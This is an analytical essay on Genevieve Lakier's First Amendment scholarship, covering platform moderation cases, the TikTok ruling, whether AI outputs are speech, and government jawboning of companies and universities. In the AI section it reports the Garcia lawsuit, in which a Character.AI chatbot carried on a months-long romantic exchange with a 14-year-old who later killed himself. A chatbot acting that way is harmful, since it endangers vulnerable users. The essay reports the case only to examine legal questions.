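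Lakier and douek called this "patently wrong" that October in *Rereading Editorial Discretion*, another post in their Knight First Amendment Institute series on misread cases. They rely mainly on Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that criticised them. Oldham read Tornillo as protecting a newspaper's own speech, reasoning that a paper is closely identified with whatever it prints. Lakier and douek answer that newspapers print plenty they don't endorse, including thousands of advertisements and an op-ed by Vladimir Putin. Cable companies don't choose every programme on their channels either, yet in the Turner litigation the Court recognised their right to editorial discretion, even though it let Congress override that right.

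Lakier and douek explain that private companies decide whose speech to carry or exclude so that government doesn't, and that courts protect those decisions because intermediaries help to maintain a public sphere that serves democracy. The protection therefore has limits. Newspapers must obey civil rights and labour law, even in hiring editors, and broadcasters must carry some candidates' speech. Platforms curate differently from newspapers and play a different part in public debate, and Lakier and douek think judges should consider those differences when deciding how much protection platforms get.

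That last point is the most useful in the post but also the least developed. Oldham could accept that editorial discretion exists to serve democratic debate, decide that platforms serve it badly, and uphold the Texas law again. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Lakier and Nelson Tebbe, is more definite. It would protect platforms' decisions only to the extent that they resemble a newspaper's. That would allow the due process and transparency rules Lakier and Tebbe had in mind, as well as requirements that platforms work with rival services, or even a ban on surveillance-based advertising.

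### What the platforms' own rules contain

Lakier has also helped to study what the platforms' rules look like. She is one of ten researchers, most of them computer scientists, who wrote *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji et al., 2024). The paper covers 43 sites, from Facebook and Pornhub to Booking.com, which were the English-language sites in the top-ranked 200 that host material from users. Their rules were scattered over help pages, blogs and terms of service, so the team wrote software that searched for keywords and followed links up to two steps from chosen starting pages. It collected 8,514 pages between May and July 2023. Human coders then labelled each relevant passage by what it did, such as defining a forbidden kind of content or explaining how to appeal, and a second coder checked the work.

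The clearest result is that copyright is very different from everything else. Each row below shows how the passages of one type divide among the three topics.

| Type of passage | Copyright | Harmful speech | Misleading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a legal requirement as the reason for moderating | 73.5% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Describes investigating the content | 14.9% | 43.0% | 42.1% |
| Describes appeals or other redress | 75.3% | 9.4% | 15.3% |

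Schaffner and colleagues largely attribute this to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects platforms from liability if they remove material when a copyright owner complains and gives the uploader a way to object. No American statute does anything similar for most harmful or misleading speech. Only 21 of the 43 platforms define anything they forbid, and most rely on examples instead. Of the 34 with community guidelines, 12 link to them from the home page, and 17 cover every element the team looked for, including a reason for the rules and a way to appeal.

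These figures count passages of published policy, so they can't show how often anyone wins an appeal or whether platforms follow their own rules. They fit Lakier's argument that ordinary statutes can give speakers protection against private companies that the Constitution does not, though that connection is an inference the study does not test. The copyright statute is a poor model, because it also encourages platforms to remove material without asking whether the complaint is right. GitHub, for example, tells users in a heading of its guide that it "Isn't The Judge".

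### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court decided the Florida and Texas cases together in Moody v. NetChoice in July 2024. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. The trade groups had challenged both laws on their face, meaning in all their applications, but the lower courts had mostly considered how the laws would affect main feeds such as Facebook's. They had hardly looked at direct messages, customer reviews or payment services, which the laws might also reach.

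In her majority opinion, Justice Kagan nevertheless told the lower courts that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it removes, labels or demotes posts in its main feed under its own standards. She added that a state may not interfere merely because it wants a better balance of views. Dorf on Law's *Do Elon Musk's Antics Show that--Gasp!!--Justice Alito had a Point* (2024) quotes her examples of posts that Texas would forbid platforms to disfavour, including those that support Nazi ideology or advocate terrorism. Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief for the trade groups, also reads the decision as treating moderation as protected. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dismissed this part of the opinion as unnecessary to the result. He also questioned how much editorial judgment algorithmic moderation involves. According to the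 Dorf on Law post, however, platforms exercise judgment when they set the algorithms' parameters.

In a footnote, Kagan set aside an important kind of feed, where algorithms respond solely to how users behave online and give them what they appear to want, without regard to any independent standard for content. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that such a feed might be treated differently. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model works out what is hateful. She left the question unanswered, but it matters in practice because machines already do much of this work. LinkedIn, in a post quoted by Schaffner and colleagues, reported that automated defences had made 99.6 per cent of some 66 million removals in the first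 half of 2021.

Moody confirmed much of what Lakier had written. In 2020 she predicted that forced access would fail, partly because of Justice Kavanaugh, who later joined Kagan's opinion in full. The majority also agreed with Lakier and douek, against Oldham, that the Constitution protects a refusal to publish. But the ruling sets back her larger hopes, because if a state may not adjust the mix of views in a private company's feed, legislatures have lost one of the most direct ways to counter private power over speech.

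People Lakier disagrees with can also use the Lochner comparison. According to *First Amendment Inversion*, Judge Oldham used it against the platforms. A critic of Lochner therefore needs a further reason to oppose the Texas law, and Lakier has one in her account of why editors' choices deserve protection. *From Gods to Google* traces the Court's sympathies to the figure of a persecuted religious minority as well as to free-market zeal. It treats 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), about a web designer who did not want to make sites for same-sex weddings, as the crucial case. Technology companies quickly began to rely on that decision. If this account is right, the Lochner comparison explains only part of the Court's sympathies.

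The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) reports that more than a year after Moody, lower courts were still struggling with the laws that decision had left undecided. It also reports that Langvardt and Rozenshtein now think the whole idea of editorial discretion distorts the debate. Moody seems to have left antitrust law intact. Szóka's *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms* (2025) notes that the decision repeated the old rule that publishers have no immunity from antitrust law. Lakier had said the same about break-ups in 2020.

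### "Lochner.com?" and Volokh's response

Lakier and douek published "Lochner.com?" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2024. As its title indicates, it applies the comparison with *Lochner*, which Lakier had examined in 2020, to the internet. Eugene Volokh responded in the review's online forum and serialised his response on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in January 2025 as *Free Speech and Private Power*. He calls the article "excellent" and agrees with much of it. He focuses on what the Court's recent cases mean for the future and mostly leaves aside whether they were right.

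Volokh reads Moody as reaffirming a right to present a curated compilation of speech, which covers the main feeds. On his reading, the Court also rejected the idea that owners have a categorical First Amendment right to control how other people use their property for speech, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains in a later instalment. That rejection matters for Lakier because it preserves cases like PruneYard, which let California require a shopping centre to admit students with a petition.

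Volokh's two points suggest that a state has more room to regulate the parts of a service that only carry messages than the parts where a company arranges them. For example, a rule against blocking private messages because of their viewpoint would be easier to defend than the same rule for a feed. The feed that only follows users' behaviour is again the hard case, because its ranking affects what everyone sees but the company may have no view about any of the content.

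### TikTok

Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December. Within days, Lakier and Jameel Jaffer, the Knight Institute's director, published an opinion piece in the *New York Times* titled "The Supreme Court Must Intervene in the TikTok Case". Lakier had already opposed Montana's attempt to ban the app.

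The Court did intervene, and on January 17, 2025 it upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and used intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users was enough to satisfy that test. Lakier responded five days later with an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, "The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment".

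The ruling is in tension with her 2020 essay, which recommended privacy law as a safe way to protect public debate, because the Court accepted a concern about data as grounds for a law that could close a forum used by half the country. Her reading of Sorrell suggests a way to distinguish this law from ordinary privacy law, though applying it here is an inference. A general privacy law would cover every company that collects such data, whereas Congress had named TikTok. The justices also noticed that the law singled out TikTok, but thought that a foreign adversary's control over the company justified the special treatment.

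### Are AI outputs speech?

The University of Chicago Law School lists no article by Lakier devoted to generative AI, but the study of moderation policies mentions the subject. Schaffner and colleagues left out deepfakes and generative AI because many platforms had no rules on them yet. They suggested that other researchers reuse their software to find policies on AI-generated posts and on collecting data to train models. Other people have extended Lakier's ideas to AI. For example, an article in a student-edited Columbia publication applies her Lochner argument to chatbots.

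The best-known case so far is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and she sued the company behind it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, allowed most of them to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's early ruling, and Conway left herself room to reconsider.

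Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that an AI system's output isn't the system's own protected speech, because the system has no constitutional rights. Nor is the output its makers' message, because they designed the system to produce almost any sentence, including many they have never thought of and would reject. The person who asks a question isn't the author of the answer either. Salib would still give AI some protection as a tool that people use for speaking and listening, but less than he would give speech itself. That would make it easier to stop a model from explaining how to build a pathogen.

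In 2026 TechFreedom, the think tank that Szóka heads, argued for protecting AI outputs. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already taken that position in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They rely partly on the rights of the companies that make the systems, but more on users' rights to hear what AI systems produce and use it in their own speech. A government that banned chatbots from criticising it would be restricting what citizens can learn, whoever the speaker is. That seems right, and it is the hardest example for Salib, because his weaker protection would have to be strong enough to stop such a ban.

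Lakier and douek argue for protecting editors' choices because of what those choices contribute to democratic debate. Extending that reasoning to AI is only an inference from their work, but it would lead a court to ask what a particular system does and worry less about finding a human message behind each sentence. A chatbot that explains a ballot measure would have a strong claim to protection, while one that plays at romance with a 14-year-old would have a weak one. The reasoning fits chatbots imperfectly, because Lakier and douek were writing about companies that select other people's speech, and a chatbot composes its own.

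The Lochner argument also gives regulators only limited help. An AI company that uses the First Amendment to defeat a safety rule resembles the businesses Lakier criticises, but she doesn't want speech to lose protection because someone profits from it. It would therefore be inconsistent to infer from her work that chatbots are mere products. A safer inference is that courts should count users' interests on both sides, including their interest in not having one company quietly decide what millions are told.

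Her article on stalking may be closer to *Garcia* than anything she has written about platforms. The Colorado law she defended there covers a whole course of conduct. By analogy, months of conversation with a chatbot might do harm that isn't apparent from any single message, and a law could address the relationship without banning any idea. This too is an inference, and the analogy has an obvious weakness. The singer in Counterman's case never wanted his messages, whereas Garcia's son kept coming back to the chatbot. A legislature would have to rely on his age, or on how the company designed the product, to justify applying the law despite his consent.

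Of her earlier proposals, those on privacy are the easiest to apply to chatbots. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and the company may keep a record of every question. She would presumably see a free-speech reason, as well as a privacy reason, for a general law limiting how long companies keep those records and who may see them. Such a law would not require anyone to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

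## When does government pressure on private companies violate free speech?

Platforms can challenge a statute in court, as their trade groups did in Texas and Florida. But officials can also seek a post's removal without a statute, by calling the platform and asking. Lawyers call this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company or institution to suppress or change speech. The word became popular after President Kennedy pressed steel companies to hold down prices in 1962 by threatening them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts.

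The steel companies raised their prices again within a year. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, explains why companies that carry other people's speech usually give in more easily. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, hinted that stations playing songs in favour of drugs might lose their licences. A few weeks later it circulated a list of 22 songs, and stations across the country dropped them. A station loses almost nothing by dropping a few songs, but losing its licence could ruin it.

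### From Bantam Books to "constitutional evasion"

In the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission on juvenile delinquency sent booksellers notices listing books and magazines it considered unfit for the young. The notices thanked booksellers for their cooperation and mentioned that the police had the same list. Officers then visited some of the shops. The commission had no power to prosecute anyone, and the state's highest court reasoned that booksellers were free to ignore the notices.

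The US Supreme Court disagreed in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The Court objected that the commission had set out to suppress books without going through the courts, where a bookseller could have defended them. It didn't ask which of the books were legally obscene. Officials could still give honest advice about how to obey the law.

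The Court did not rule on another case of this kind for six decades, and lower courts reached conflicting results. In *Informal Government Coercion and The Problem of "Jawboning"*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Lakier (2021) traced the confusion to a second precedent, Blum v. Yaretsky (1982). In that case, about private nursing homes, the Court held that the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Relying on Blum, a judge dismissed a claim by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death-row prisoner whose commentaries National Public Radio had cancelled. The judge said the network could have refused even if members of Congress had threatened its funding. But a court relying on Bantam Books ruled against a Chicago-area sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving the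 classified advertising site Backpage.com, even though he had little prospect of prosecuting the companies.

Lakier saw good reasons for both approaches, since a narrow rule lets officials pressure companies that have little reason to resist, while a broad one might deter officials from criticising powerful platforms that deserve it. She tentatively preferred the Bantam Books approach, but thought courts still had to decide whether it matters that an official speaks in public or singles out particular posts. She also asked whether Democratic politicians who wanted platforms to act against Donald Trump had been trying to persuade or to intimidate, and answered, "Surely a little bit of both."

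Two years later, the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled in Missouri v. Biden that federal officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing or "significantly encouraging" platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. Many commentators objected that encouragement shouldn't count as a violation. In *Jawboning as a Problem of Constitutional Evasion* (2023), a post for the Knight Institute, Lakier agreed that the court had gone too far, since its reasoning could cover officials who merely gave platforms useful information. But she thought encouragement could be unconstitutional. In an earlier case, a town official hinted to a bank that the town would look more favorably on the bank's development plans if it got rid of a billboard, and the bank promptly ended the billboard's lease.

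Lakier called the harm "constitutional evasion", meaning the regulation of speech beyond the reach of courts and therefore of the First Amendment. At the time, she wanted courts to ask how likely the pressure was to make a company act because the government wished it, rather than because the company agreed. In her 2026 article, she puts more weight on what the official was trying to do, largely because of a case the Supreme Court decided in the meantime.

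### NRA v. Vullo and Murthy v. Missouri

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. She was already investigating insurance sold under the National Rifle Association's name, some of which broke state law, when a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. According to the NRA, Vullo then privately told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped providing NRA-branded policies. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the group. Several companies cut ties with the NRA.

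In May 2024 all nine justices agreed that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may not do indirectly what the Constitution bars her from doing directly, and that an offer of leniency can coerce just as a threat can. The case had not reached trial, so the Court assumed the NRA's account was true. The case then returned to the appeals court, which held in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

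Four weeks after Vullo, the Court decided Murthy v. Missouri, previously called Missouri v. Biden. The plaintiffs, two states and several social media users, said that the White House, the FBI and health officials had pressed platforms to suppress their posts. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure caused a particular platform to restrict their speech, or that this was likely to happen again. The Court never decided whether the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment.

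The two rulings fit together awkwardly. An official can violate the Constitution under Vullo even if the pressure fails, but under Murthy a user whose post has disappeared must show that the pressure worked, usually without knowing what anyone said to the platform. Lakier thinks a platform could sue without such proof, because the threat interferes with its own editorial choices. Leah Litman, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, is less sure that the platforms would have won in Murthy. Companies also seldom sue the officials who regulate them. The NRA, rather than the insurers, brought the New York case, and Backpage, rather than the credit card companies, sued the sheriff.

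### The test Lakier draws from Vullo

In a June 2026 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Lakier reads *Vullo* to mean that an official violates the First Amendment by trying to punish or suppress speech through conduct that a reasonable person would take, in context, as a threat of government action. On her reading, a promised benefit counts as a threat. She calls the rule categorical because an official can break it even if the threat is small, fails, or targets speech that turns out to have no constitutional protection.

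The same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on its motive. Vullo could enforce insurance law against companies that had broken it, but not to punish the NRA for promoting guns. Looking at motive also leaves officials room to speak. President Biden could accuse platforms of "killing people" with vaccine misinformation, as long as he didn't attach a penalty, and the FBI can warn a platform about a dangerous account if it lets the platform decide what to do.

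Lakier would apply the rule more widely than courts have. She would include members of Congress who can credibly threaten a hearing or a funding cut. She would also include officials who press companies to carry speech, as Trump did in 2020 when he threatened to regulate or close platforms that he said silenced conservatives. Threats of bad publicity would count too. The sheriff's staff told a credit card company that he would be kinder to it at his press conference if it dropped Backpage. Lakier says he was free to criticise the company in public, but not to offer to hold back if it complied. This distinction is sensible for something close to blackmail, but it is harder to apply to ordinary politics, where critics usually imply that they'll stop once the company changes its ways.

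Other scholars find less in the decision than Lakier does. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, writes in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* that people who had hoped for an analytical framework were disappointed. Litman finds Lakier's reading persuasive, but points out that if courts must weigh all the circumstances, the size of the threat might still be one of them. She also wants to know how Lakier would have decided *Murthy* on the merits.

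That omission matters because motive is hardest to establish in cases like Murthy. Officials who think a post is killing people want both to persuade the platform and to get the post removed, and they may control things the platform needs. Lakier's 2021 answer, "a little bit of both", describes them well, but it is unclear from her test how a court should treat mixed motives. Evidence can also be hard to get. The NRA could make some of its allegations about Vullo only because a confidential source had talked.

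### Universities and Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In *Title VI Turned Upside Down*, Lakier praises the law for giving institutions a financial reason to treat people equally. A university can violate Title VI by tolerating severe harassment, and may then lose its federal funds.

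After the campus protests over Gaza, the Biden administration's Education Department reached agreements with the University of Michigan, the City University of New York and Lafayette College. FIRE, a group that defends free speech on campus, objected. It said the schools had rightly treated some of the speech as protected, including a post with the phrase "from the river to the sea", but the department had told them this was not enough. In *Title VI as a Jawbone*, an essay for the Knight Institute, Lakier warned that the department might be using its power to enforce anti-discrimination law to make universities punish speech that it could not punish directly.

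Her later test helps to sort out the problem. The threat is serious because few universities can easily do without federal money. The department also has no power to discipline a student for a political slogan. Motive is harder to judge. An official who sincerely wants to protect Jewish students from harassment may still frighten administrators into punishing too much, and could send the same letter as an official who simply wants the slogans to stop.

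The evidence of motive is stronger for the Trump administration's later actions against universities. In March 2025, it cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia and threatened the funding of 60 colleges and universities under Title VI (Sieff, 2025). Lakier writes that the administration used such threats to change how universities regulate student speech and teach controversial subjects, which she considers "quite blatant" jawboning. A demand about teaching is hard to explain as a remedy for harassment, so it is evidence that the government aimed to change what people say.

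### Is the Trump administration's conduct unprecedented?

Lakier debated this with Anthony Fowler, a political scientist at Chicago, on *The Public Forum Under Pressure*, a Battle of the Branches podcast episode hosted by their colleague William Baude. She said there was "an epidemic of jawboning" and called the Trump administration's use of it unprecedented in scale and openness. Fowler replied that Obama and Biden had done "exactly that". Their officials had read broad duties into Title VI and Title IX (the latter bans sex discrimination in education), and universities that refused to comply risked their funding. He suspected that academics had kept quiet because they agreed with what those administrations wanted.

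Lakier conceded that Biden's use of both laws was problematic and that people on the left should have worried more about federal power over the meaning of discrimination. But she thought that a failure to object earlier didn't make the two cases equal. She said the Biden rules on Title IX concerned matters such as pronouns, whereas the Trump administration was going after universities' core academic work. It was also treating protest slogans as enough to create a hostile environment, though under longstanding federal policy political speech should not count. And it was using research grants, security clearances, immigration and tax law at once.

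Fowler's argument about method is stronger than Lakier's. *The Six Bureaucracy* (Gersen and Suk Gersen 2025) describes how officials used nonbinding guidance to change universities' policies under Title IX, and then tried the same approach under Title VI. But Lakier is more persuasive about breadth, because none of Fowler's examples involved so many parts of government acting against the same institutions. Fowler also pointed out that nobody knows how much pressure earlier governments applied in secret. Lakier agreed that the history of American jawboning has yet to be written, so it is safer to call the recent campaign unusually open and wide-ranging than to say that there has never been so much jawboning.

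### Public money and private institutions

In the same conversation, Lakier linked the problem to the public/private distinction. The First Amendment rests on the assumption that private institutions make their own decisions about speech, but many depend on government for money, licences and permissions. She thinks that for decades officials more or less respected norms against exploiting that dependence. Since the 1940s, for example, the federal government had funded a growing amount of university research but rarely threatened to withdraw the money over what universities said. Those norms have been collapsing, perhaps since before Trump. She also discussed the public/private distinction in a 2025 essay on federal spending cuts, and she co-organised a conference at Yale on free speech in crisis.

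By Lakier's account, newspaper editors used to hold back stories at the government's request because they trusted its reasons, so officials rarely needed threats. She suggested that officials may now make threats because that trust has gone. But she doubted this explanation, because Columbia had been "bending over backwards" to avoid a confrontation and was threatened anyway.

Her test is harder to apply to spending than to regulation. The government does not have to fund any particular university, and it may cut a programme to save money or because its priorities have changed. A demand attached to the cut, such as a new rule on protests, helps show that the purpose was to control speech. Without such a demand, a court has much less evidence of that purpose, even if everyone on campus understands the message.

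### What Lakier would change

Lakier doesn't expect courts to solve the problem alone. She supports laws requiring officials to disclose when they ask companies to act on speech, and suggests that companies could be required to report such requests too. She would also let people claim damages from federal officials who violate the First Amendment. Congress long ago allowed such claims against state officials but not federal ones. Agencies can also write rules for their own staff. The FBI did this before the Murthy ruling, telling agents to make clear that platforms were free to refuse its requests.

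Lakier proposes limiting the discretion that makes officials' threats believable, and calls this perhaps the most important proposal. A regulator who must follow fixed criteria when renewing a licence or approving a merger is less able to use that decision to pressure a company. Lakier gives few details, and such limits would have a drawback, since regulators also use discretion to excuse minor violations and respond to unusual cases.

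In *The JAWBONE Act* (June 2026), Clay Calvert welcomed the measure of that name as a sensible start and included AI-generated speech among the things officials may try to control informally. Lakier thinks Congress is unlikely to act firmly for now and looks to the states to protect institutions within their borders. Disclosure would help most with the private phone calls that users could not prove in *Murthy*. It would help Columbia much less, since the university already knew what the government wanted and what it might lose by refusing.
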